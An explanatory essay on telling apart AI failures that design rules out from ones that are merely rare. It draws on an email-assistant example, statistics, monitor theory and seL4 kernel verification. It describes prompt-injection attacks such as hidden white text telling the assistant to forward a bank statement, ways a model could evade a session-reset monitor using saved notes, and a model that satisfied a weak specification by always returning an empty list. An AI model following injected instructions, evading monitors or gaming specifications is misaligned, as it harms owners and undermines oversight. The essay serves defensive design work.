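# When an AI failure can honestly be called impossible by design

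## The difference between ruling a failure out and making it rare

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, in which the model also uses tools to search files, run code or handle email. Developers can usually make a bad outcome less frequent by training the model or screening its inputs and outputs. Sometimes they can make the outcome impossible, whatever the model writes, by limiting what the rest of the system can do. A user may see no failures in either case, but the evidence for each is quite different, and someone who deliberately tries to cause a failure may still succeed if it is only rare.

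Claims of impossibility mostly concern four kinds of failure. Hallucination is output that is false or unsupported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as plausible falsehood and mentions a common alternative definition, text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. A jailbreak is user input that makes a model produce output its developer meant it to refuse. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. (The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection, because it also counts an attack typed by the user as a direct form.) Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something the deceiver does not believe is true, so an honest mistake doesn't count.

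An email assistant that reads a person's inbox and writes summaries can fail in all four ways. It hallucinates if it reports a meeting that no message mentions. Its owner jailbreaks it by talking it into drafting a threat. A stranger injects a prompt by sending the owner a message that contains, in white text on a white background, an order to forward the latest bank statement to a given address. The assistant deceives if it reports having read every message when its record of the task shows that it skipped half. Such products are in ordinary use, and Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, warned users that letting the model send mail without their approval could create problems.

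### An assistant trained not to send, and one that cannot

Suppose the owner wants an assistant that never sends anything. One developer trains the model on thousands of examples in which it declines to send, but leaves the send function connected. A second developer disconnects the function. The software around the second developer's model recognises only three requests (search the mailbox, open a message, show text to the owner), and its access token from the mail provider permits only reading.

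An agent's model only writes text. When that text matches a set format, such as the name of a function followed by a recipient and a message, an ordinary program carries out the request. Training makes the model less likely to write a send request, but it rarely lowers the probability to zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that language models commonly give every string a positive probability, including false ones, and the same applies to a string that calls the send function. Leaving the send function out of the product rules the failure out, because no code responds to that string however often the model writes it. No mail is sent even if a stranger has taken complete control of what the model writes.

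Architecture here means the parts of a system whose effect does not depend on what the model learned. (In machine learning the word more often means the layout of a neural network.) The list of functions the model can call is architecture, and so are the permissions on its access token. A second model that screens the first one's requests is not, even though it sits outside the first, because its verdicts depend on its own training. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue this strongly in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. A model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, with no unforgeable mark of who wrote which part, and an attacker can imitate any marker that consists of text. A learned filter reading the same stream has the same weakness. Their proof is only a sketch, and it shows that a successful forgery exists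 without showing that anyone will find it, but its existence is enough to refute a claim that failure is impossible.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, reached a similar view in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Databases once had a comparable problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send commands and data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. The post therefore recommends safeguards outside the model, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. By this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to send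 mail from the user's account, since few users would let the stranger do so.

Ruling a failure out by design also limits what the system can do. The assistant without a send function can't answer a routine message while its owner is asleep, which is much of what people want from such a product. Kalai and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that makes no errors because it always outputs "I don't know". Almost any failure is easy to rule out in a system that does nothing, so the value of an impossibility claim depends on how much useful work the system can still do.

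### Three strengths of evidence

The weakest evidence is a test on a finite set of inputs. If a team feeds the assistant 10,000 emails and it sends nothing, the team has learned only how the assistant handled those emails on those runs. Most models pick their words partly at random, so the same email might produce a different result on another run.

A claim about a distribution of inputs goes further by estimating, with stated confidence, how often the assistant fails on inputs that arrive in a specified way, such as one company's ordinary mail. The estimate is based on testing and on the assumption that the test emails are a fair sample of future mail.

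A universal guarantee holds for every input or action in a stated set, so an attacker can't defeat it by choosing a clever one from that set. Szyller's (2026) lecture slides on machine-learning security, *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, place guarantees on a spectrum from "we tested it" to "provably holds". Moon and Varshney (2026) rank guarantees in the same order in *Containment Verification*.

Testing can rule a failure out only when there are few enough inputs to try them all. An engineer can try all 256 settings of a device with eight switches. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a short email of 100 tokens could be any of 10^500 sequences. A guarantee that covers all of them has to come from reasoning about how the system works. That reasoning is short for the assistant without a send function, because the program can only do one of three things, whatever the email contains, and none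 of them sends mail.

### What zero failures in 10,000 trials supports

Let p be the true probability that the assistant sends mail on a randomly drawn email. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe it as very accurate for large n in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. For 10,000 trials, the rule gives 3 in 10,000 and the exact answer is 2.995 in 10,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths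 or complications, and reminded them that an event missing from a series may still happen.

An assistant that handles a million emails a day and sends an unwanted message in three of every 10,000 would send 300 unwanted messages daily. It would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through a test of 10,000 trials without a failure. Supporting a rate below one in a million with the same 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. Each tenfold reduction in the upper bound on the failure rate requires ten times as many trials, and no number of trials can bring that bound to zero.

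Even this much holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same source as the real mail. Ten thousand emails generated from 50 templates may carry little more information than 50 emails.

The sampling assumption fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. If one email in a billion makes the trained assistant send, ten thousand random trials have a 99.999% chance of missing it, and the bound of 3 in 10,000 will still be true of ordinary mail. But an attacker who finds that email, by persistence or by studying the model, can send it to every user of the product. The failure rate on the attacker's chosen inputs may then be close to 100%, and the clean test did not measure that rate.

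An agent can be hijacked far more often by attacks written for its model than by existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran on an agent using a 2024 version of Claude. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Testers then wrote attacks for that model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Repeating each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate across five kinds of malicious task from 57% to 80%.

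Later models resist attacks much better, but some attacks still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, so there was no sign of attackers running out of ideas. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance, someone who sends 140 emails, which costs almost nothing, has slightly better than even odds that at least one works.

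Developers now report failure rates of zero on some tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 model succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios when a protective layer scanned incoming data and blocked dangerous actions. Without the layer, the rate was 3.7%. This is a substantial achievement and probably matters a great deal to users, but it is weak evidence that failure is impossible. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent draws, which is a generous assumption for a security benchmark, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time. Szyller objects to all such audits because failed attacks only measure the attackers who took part, and so put no bound on the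 failure rate.

### The form of an honest claim

A developer who means "impossible" should be able to complete this sentence:

> For every input or action in set T, system S never produces event P, provided assumptions A hold.

In computer security, a specification is a precise statement of what a system must never do or must always do. "The assistant never misuses the owner's email" is too vague, because two reasonable people could watch the same run and disagree about whether the assistant had misused the email. An engineer can check a statement like "The mail provider never accepts an outgoing message from this program."

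A threat model is a statement of who may attack, what they can see and change, and what they are assumed unable to do. Dziemian and colleagues wrote a clear one for their competition. Their attacker controls one portion of one outside source, such as an email. The attacker sees the conversation so far and knows exactly which action to provoke, but gets only one turn. Real attackers usually know less, but they can come back and adapt to the agent's replies, which the competition's rules excluded.

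The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. A proof about the assistant's code might assume that the operating system, the programming language and the mail provider's handling of tokens all work correctly. A good design keeps the model out of the trusted base, so the guarantee does not depend on what the model learned. The proof boundary is the line between what a proof covers and what it assumes. Developers can extend what the proof covers, for instance by verifying the code that checks tokens, but some assumptions about the world always remain.

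### The blanks filled in

For the assistant with no send function, the completed claim looks like this:

- T is every text the model could write, in reply to any mail or request, including mail from an attacker who controls the model's output completely.
- S is one named version of the program, with its three functions and its read-only token.
- P is the event that the mail provider accepts an outgoing message at the program's request.
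- A has three parts: the three functions are the model's only way to affect anything outside the program; the provider refuses to send mail for a read-only token; and nobody changes the program or the token, or breaks into the machine they sit on.

With those blanks filled, the claim is a universal guarantee, and a person can check the central step by reading a short piece of code. It can still turn out false, most plausibly because nobody noticed that some other function can also send mail. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how this happened with customer-service chatbots, many of which offer to email the customer a transcript of the conversation. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security firm Intigriti, found that some of them did not properly check who was asking, and got them to send what amounted to phishing emails from the company's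 own address. If the inbox assistant's "show text to the owner" function also offered a copy by email, the first assumption would fail. It could also fail if someone later added a calendar function, since calendar services commonly email the people on an invitation, or if a developer swapped in a token with full permissions while fixing a bug and forgot to swap it back.

The claim can also stay true while the owner comes to harm. The assistant might draft a reply containing an attacker's bank details, and the owner might paste it into a message and send it. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an assistant received a hidden instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A read-only token would stop the assistant from marking the email but not from leaving it out, so the owner would miss the deadline even though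 no mail had left the account.

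## Stating the failure and the adversary precisely

The claim about the assistant with no send function was easy to state because its event P, the mail provider accepting an outgoing message, happens at one moment in one run, and a program can recognise it. Many outcomes developers want to rule out don't have that form. Computer scientists worked out fairly exactly which requirements a program can enforce, mostly before language models existed.

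### Safety, liveness and comparisons between runs

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever). A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More exactly, if a run violates the property, some finite opening part of the run already violates it, and nothing later can undo the violation. "The assistant never sends mail" is a safety property. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safe" and needn't involve danger. Alpern and Schneider's examples include serving requests in the order they arrive.

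A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so any finite start of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "The assistant eventually summarises every message" is a liveness property. Nobody can show at any particular moment that the assistant has violated it, because the assistant could still write any missing summary later.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. To split a property P, let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be every run except those in Q but not in P. The runs in both Q and L are exactly the runs in P, and the rest of the proof shows that L is a liveness property. An engineer proves the safety part by finding a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, and usually proves the liveness part by finding a quantity that keeps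 falling and can't fall forever. Claims that a failure is impossible are nearly always claims about safety properties.

Some requirements can't be judged from single runs. Suppose the assistant also maintains a calendar that colleagues can see, and the owner wants nothing in their medical mail to affect it. The calendar shows the owner as busy from two to three on Tuesday. To learn whether medical mail influenced that entry, someone would have to compare this run with another in which only the medical mail was changed. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it allows or forbids a system's whole collection of runs. The paper's leading example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with secret access have no effect on what other users observe.

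Hyperproperties are also easier to lose during development. Engineers often prove a requirement for a simple abstract model and then show that the real program does only what the model allows, which they call refinement. This step preserves any property of single runs, but it can break a hyperproperty, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. A system arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the system allows, but it leaks the secret every time.

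### What a monitor can enforce

A common way to enforce a rule is to run a monitor beside the program that halts it just before it breaks the rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes one run, so its rule must be about single runs, which excludes noninterference. The program could stop at any point, and the monitor has no information about later steps, so it must halt a run whose opening part is unacceptable even if later steps might have made the run acceptable. Every rejection happens after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these conditions rejects runs based on their finite opening parts, which makes it a safety property.

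Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program opens a file. The rule has no entry for a send in the second state, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. In another example, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving the customer, but it can't make the seller serve, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

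A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the owner requires a summary of each message within an hour. The deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because missing it is a definite bad event. But halting the assistant can't prevent that event, since the hour will pass anyway.

The result doesn't apply to a compiler or theorem prover, which works from the program's text and can reason about all its runs at once. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. A monitor can also enforce a stricter safety property that implies the property the owner wants. For example, halting every attempt to open the medical folder keeps its contents out of the shared calendar, but the assistant can't remind the owner about a check-up.

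Schneider also warns that a formal rule about sending matches the informal one only if it covers every way to send a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The chatbots that emailed transcripts to strangers had such a hidden way to send messages.

### Actions and meanings

Schneider's monitors can use only conditions that a program can always evaluate, such as "this payment exceeds €500", which requires comparing two numbers. "This text is false" has the logical form of a safety property, since a false statement appears at a definite point in a run, but no known program can recognise false statements in general. The same is true of "harmful" and "misleading", which depend on who reads the text and what they will do with it.

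Some products make this division explicit. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a layer that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. The layer first rewrites each request in a standard form, so that two requests to send the same email count as one action even if their fields are in a different order. It then allows, refuses or postpones the action under a fixed policy. The design assumes that an attacker may have compromised the agent's reasoning. It puts the correctness of intent and the interpretation of meaning out of scope, so the layer can check the recipient's address but not whether the message is a lie.

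Fatmi's claim that nothing can bypass the layer is less well supported. In the benchmark's normal mode, 99.93% of execution attempts passed the coverage test, but a universal claim requires 100%. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced.

Developers often check meaning with a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed output the judge approves. If the model and the judge always finish running, the system provably never shows anything the judge rejects. The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is defining the judge. If the judge is a trained classifier, the proof still holds, but users see any output the classifier wrongly approves.

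### Four readings of "no hallucination"

Suppose the owner asks when their dental appointment is, and the assistant answers "Thursday, 14:00", the time given in the clinic's confirmation email. But on Tuesday the receptionist phoned and moved the appointment to Friday, and nobody sent an email about the change.

| Reading of "no hallucination" | Requirement in this case | Result | Can a program check it? |
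|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The answer is a weekday and a time | Pass | Yes |
| Drawn from an allowed list | The clinic offers that slot | Pass | Yes |
| Supported by a given source | The confirmation email gives that time | Pass | Exact quotation yes, support in general no |
| True of the world | The appointment is at that time | Fail | Only against records it assumes are correct |

A developer can guarantee a well-formed answer, or one from an allowed list, with ordinary code that discards everything else. It is harder to guarantee that a source supports the answer. A program can confirm that the words "Thursday, 14:00" occur in an email, but the email might say "we can no longer offer you Thursday, 14:00". Checking whether a passage supports a paraphrase means interpreting both, so developers usually give that task to another model.

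To check whether an answer is true, the program would need something like the clinic's own diary. The guarantee would then be that the answer matches the diary, and the diary's accuracy would become part of the trusted base. Guaranteeing real quotations from real documents therefore doesn't rule out plausible falsehoods.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

A sceptic may cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, to argue that nobody can prove anything about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how someone wrote it, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

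Melo and colleagues give the intuition for why no verifier can correctly judge whether every program behaves well. Given any verifier that always returns a verdict, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, misbehaving if the verifier approves it and behaving well otherwise. The verifier is wrong about that program.

The theorem still allows many guarantees. Whether an arbitrary program ever sends mail is undecidable, but it is easy to write a checker that rejects any program containing the send function. If that function is the only way to send mail, the checker never approves a program that sends mail, though it also rejects harmless programs that contain the function but never call it. Type systems in programming languages make a similar trade-off. A designer can also write a program so that the property is easy to prove,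 which is why Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary". Engineers can build an unlimited number of systems with a given property by starting from a few components proven to have it and using only operations that preserve it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI able to run arbitrary computations is undecidable. Rice's theorem does imply that no single procedure can decide such a property for all of these systems, but a particular system may still be verifiable. The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some true alignment properties have no proof within a given formal framework. That gives no reason to think these include the property a designer cares about in a system built to have it.

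Computing time is a more practical obstacle. Melo and colleagues note that a simple network with an input of L bits always finishes, so in principle an engineer could check all 2^L inputs, but each extra bit doubles the work. Running the network in a loop, as agents do, can remove the guarantee that it finishes, unless the developer limits the number of steps. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result that verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means every known general method takes impractically long in the worst case. These results matter for claims about what a trained network will output, but they hardly affect the assistant with no send function, because its proof doesn't examine the network.

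### Specifications that constrain nothing

A correct proof can be worthless if the specification is too weak. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system that never receives a request. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. Researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with specifications that every system satisfies vacuously.

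Language models can exploit weak specifications when they write code to satisfy them. In one task from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a model had to write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and prove that it met the specification. The specification required the result to be in order, and required that a number appear in the result exactly when it was in the original list and occurred once in the result. The model's program always returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. An empty list is in order, and it meets the second requirement because it contains no numbers, which makes both sides of the "exactly when" false for every number.

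Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a theorem about Fresnel integrals that looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a review found that two of the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion. The same test is worth applying to the assumptions A in a claim of impossibility.

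### Systems with no defined unsafe state

*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a blog post from May 2023, extends this worry to ordinary claims that a model is safe. A system can be verified only against a requirement it could fail. For example, a metal rod is rated for a range of loads and temperatures, and it fails if it bends too far within that range. Language models have no comparable standard, so the post concludes that verifying their safety is meaningless.

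Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that a rod in a car is just as safe whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Another observed that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, even though no standard for one exists. A third argued that the ARC evaluators' failure to make GPT-4 do dangerous things was evidence that doing so is hard. The author then narrowed the claim to say that you can call a system safe in some specific way only if you can say what being unsafe in that way would mean.

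The replies are right about the word "safe", which can describe a fact that nobody has checked. They don't help a developer who says "impossible", because without a defined event P there is nothing to prove. Khlaaf (2023) similarly argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that general-purpose models have so many applications that assessing their risks is intractable until someone defines the conditions in which a model is supposed to work. Khlaaf describes those conditions with an operational design domain, a tool borrowed from self-driving cars.

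Khlaaf also distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. An email agent needs both, because a hostile email can make the agent act against its owner.

### Who the adversary is

An ordinary user makes mistakes and odd requests but isn't looking for a failure, so measured failure rates are informative. An adaptive attacker at the keyboard chooses each prompt based on the last reply, so a guarantee has to cover every prompt they could type. Someone who plants a hostile document can't type as the user and may get only one attempt, but their victim is the user. A developer can also treat the model itself as the adversary and assume it may write whatever text would do the most damage. This assumption covers a model that an attacker has taken over. It also covers a model that does what its developers want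 during training and switches to another objective in deployment, a possibility that Melo and colleagues discuss.

Suppose a developer fits Schneider's two-state monitor to an inbox assistant that can send mail. Once the assistant has opened a message, it can't send anything for the rest of the session. This protects an ordinary owner who asks for a summary of a private message and then tells the assistant to send it to the wrong person. (It also stops the assistant from replying to anything it has read, so few people would want it.)

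The monitor works well against a hostile email from a stranger. The stranger's instructions reach the model only when it opens the message, and by then the monitor blocks it from sending, however cleverly the instructions are worded. This assumes that a stranger's words can reach the model only through an opened message. If search results include subject lines, and the monitor doesn't count a search as reading, the stranger can put the instructions in the subject line and reach the model while it can still send.

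The same monitor is useless against an owner who wants to jailbreak the assistant. Without opening any mail, the owner can talk the assistant into writing and sending a threat, and the monitor never leaves its starting state.

The monitor can also fail when the adversary is the model itself. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions but the monitor resets each time, the model can open a bank statement on Monday, copy the account number into its notes, and email the number to someone on Tuesday before opening any messages. Neither session breaks the rule. To prevent this, the developer has to preserve the monitor's state between sessions or count reading the notes as reading mail.

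Asking the owner to approve every outgoing message can stop a hostile email if the owner reads the request carefully, but an owner who wants to send a threat will approve it. If the model writes the description that the owner sees, it can also describe one message and send another, so ordinary code has to display the actual recipient and text.

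## What a machine-checked proof covers and what it leaves to trust

The monitors in these examples are ordinary programs, so they have bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, which gives thousands of bugs in a mainstream operating system with tens of millions of lines. Those bugs matter to every guarantee about an AI assistant because the operating system controls the memory that holds the monitor, so an attacker who takes over the operating system can switch the monitor off.

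In 2009 a team in Sydney finished proving that a kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only a few jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves files, networking and almost all device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, give its size as 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, a readable form of the processor's own instructions.

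People wrote the proof in a formal language, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The central idea is refinement, and a much smaller example program is enough to show how it works.

### Refinement on a toy program

A clinic has eight appointment slots, numbered 0 to 7, and wants a program that gives each caller a free one. The abstract specification describes what should happen and leaves out how:

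> The state is the set of free slots, initially all eight. The operation `take` removes any one slot from the set and returns it, or returns −1 if the set is empty.

The C program keeps a single number:

```c
int next = 0;

int take(void) {
    if (next == 8) return -1;
    next = next + 1;
    return next - 1;
}
```

To compare the two, an engineer first defines a relation between their states. Here the relation holds when the free slots are exactly those numbered `next` through 7. It holds at the start, when `next` is 0 and all eight slots are free.

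The engineer then proves that every step of the program matches a step the specification allows, and that the relation still holds after the step. Suppose `next` is 3, so the free set is {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. The program returns 3 and changes `next` to 4. The specification allows `take` to remove slot 3, leaving {4, 5, 6, 7}, which is the set related to `next` = 4. The same argument works for any value of `next` from 0 to 7. When `next` is 8, the free set is empty and both the program and the specification return −1. So no run of the program does anything the specification forbids. This method is called forward simulation.

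The argument also depends on `next` never exceeding 8. If it reached 9, the test `next == 8` would fail and the program would hand out slot 9, which doesn't exist. "`next` is between 0 and 8" is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. `take` preserves it because it adds 1 only when `next` is below 8. But suppose a second programmer adds a function for long appointments that increases `next` by 2. From 7 it jumps to 9, and every later caller gets a nonexistent slot. The proof would fail at the new function, even though `take` hadn't changed.

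Once the refinement proof is done, the engineer can reason about the specification alone. In the specification, two callers never get the same slot, because `take` removes each slot it returns and nothing puts one back. The engineer can conclude that the C program has this property too without rereading the code. The proof doesn't guarantee an afternoon slot to a caller who can only come then, because the specification allows `take` to return any free slot.

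### The same method on a kernel

Klein and colleagues used three layers. The kernel's scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows the difference between them. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification requires it to search a set of queues from highest priority to lowest. The C code does the same with pointers and tightly packed data. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinements chain together, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

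The proof covers every program that might run on the kernel, because the team modelled a user program as able to change any memory it can access in any way. Klein and colleagues note that this includes malicious programs. A developer who treats a language model as the adversary makes the same kind of assumption and gets the same benefit, because the proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted part behaves.

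seL4 has more than 150 invariants, compared with one in the toy program. Some are simple, such as the requirement that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Others justify shortcuts in the code. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it makes one quick pointer comparison. A chain of invariants implies that if this check passes, nothing in the system can still use what was stored there. Establishing the invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement.

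The team calls this result functional correctness. As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, every call to it eventually returns, and no malformed request can subvert it. Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that students' projects and a port to another processor had already exposed. In one case, the hardware used 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but the code checked for zero in one place.

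The proof took 200,000 lines of script, or about 23 for each line of C. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof about 20, including 9 spent on tools that other projects could reuse. Later changes also took more work than they would in ordinary software. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

Effort on this scale used to be the main reason not to verify software, but AI is quickly reducing it. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). Nobody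 has to trust Claude, because the checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. Someone still has to read the specification, as the sorting program that always returned an empty list showed.

### Proofs above and below the C code

A proof that C code meets its specification still leaves the specification and the compiler to trust. The specification might be bad, and Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's remark that the code may have "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". A faulty compiler could also turn correct C into incorrect machine code.

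*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports proofs that narrow both gaps. For the upper gap, the team proved that the kernel enforces integrity, so a program can't change data without authorisation. They also proved confidentiality, in the form of noninterference, which needed separate work because refinement can break a requirement that compares one run with another.

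Both theorems depend on how a developer sets the system up. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, for example, integrity fails if the developer gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other. For some versions of seL4, another proof covers the program that sets up these permissions from a written description.

For the lower gap, the team built a tool that proves the compiled kernel behaves like the C code. This shows only that the compiler compiled this kernel correctly, not that it is correct in general. The guarantee requires nothing more, and this is much easier than verifying a compiler of several hundred thousand lines.

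### What remains on trust in 2026

The table lists each assumption of the C-level proof and what has happened to it since. Most of the information comes from the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Taken on trust | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Removed on versions with binary verification |
| Hand-written assembly code | Remains, about 340 lines on Arm processors |
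| Code that starts the kernel | Remains, about 1,200 lines |
| Management of the processor's caches and address-translation buffer | Remains |
| Processor and memory chips | Remain |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Remain; their drivers need separate verification |

The last row matters because a network card that can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the kernel, and no proof about the kernel's code can prevent that. Some computers have a unit that restricts where devices may write, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the proofs cover this unit.

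The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The team knows this is false, because the model omits timing, and information about one program may leak to another through how long an operation takes. The theorem is still correct, but it covers only the channels in the model.

A proof also applies only to particular versions of the kernel. For 64-bit Intel processors, the Foundation lists a proof of functional correctness but none of integrity or confidentiality. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, completed the confidentiality proof in August 2026. Two months earlier, it had proved functional correctness on RISC-V, another processor family, for a version of the kernel that can guarantee processor time to critical tasks.

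No completed proof covers a kernel running on several processor cores. The clinic program shows why such a proof is difficult. If two cores run `take` at the same moment, both may read `next` as 3 and give their callers slot 3. The proof above relies on the unstated assumption that one call finishes before the next begins. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules proofs for a multicore design, with a separate copy of the kernel on each core, for the third quarter of 2028.

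Experience so far suggests that the proof boundary is in the right place. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of code and hardware that the proofs take on trust. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed one that let a program with enough permissions crash even verified versions of seL4 through cache maintenance.

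Trusting the proof also means trusting the program that checks it. Only a very small part of Isabelle has to be correct for its proofs to be sound, and a separate program can recheck them. The comparison of C with machine code relies partly on automated solvers, which offer somewhat less assurance. The Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry first about the hardware and the unverified code, which seems right given where the defects have appeared.

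### How the seL4 team words its claims

In the slides for their 2009 talk on the seL4 kernel, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues claimed "0 bugs" with an asterisk, and the footnote read "conditions apply". That was a joke, but the team's later writing also attaches conditions to strong claims. The seL4 Foundation writes that its conclusion about confidentiality "holds only for the channels visible in the model". For one step, about how the kernel reads its own memory, the proof checker could not force the argument to be complete, so the Foundation tells readers "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

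In the slides *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick rejects several inferences that a customer might draw. Someone who downloads the seL4 kernel doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, because they may have chosen an unverified version. Building on a verified version doesn't show that the whole system isolates its parts, because that depends on the system's design and setup. Developers of AI products could apply the same reasoning to an agent, since verifying its permission checker doesn't verify the whole agent.

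Heiser makes a bolder claim, that with seL4 "you only have to trust mathematics", but even he adds in brackets that you also have to trust the proof's assumptions and the hardware.

### The three demands on a reference monitor

Isolation between programs is useful only if something decides correctly what may cross it. In 1972 James Anderson wrote a report for the US Air Force, the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, that described such a component and called it a reference monitor. It checks each attempt by a program to use a resource against a list of what that program may do. Anderson made three demands of the mechanism that does the checking:

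1. It must check every attempt, with no way around it.
2. Nobody may be able to tamper with it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson's demands are about whether a real monitor enforces its rule at all, whereas Schneider's result in the previous section is about which rules a monitor can enforce in principle. The customer-service chatbots failed the first demand because mail could leave through the transcript function. A monitor script stored in a folder the agent can edit fails the second, because the agent, or anyone who has hijacked it, could rewrite the script.

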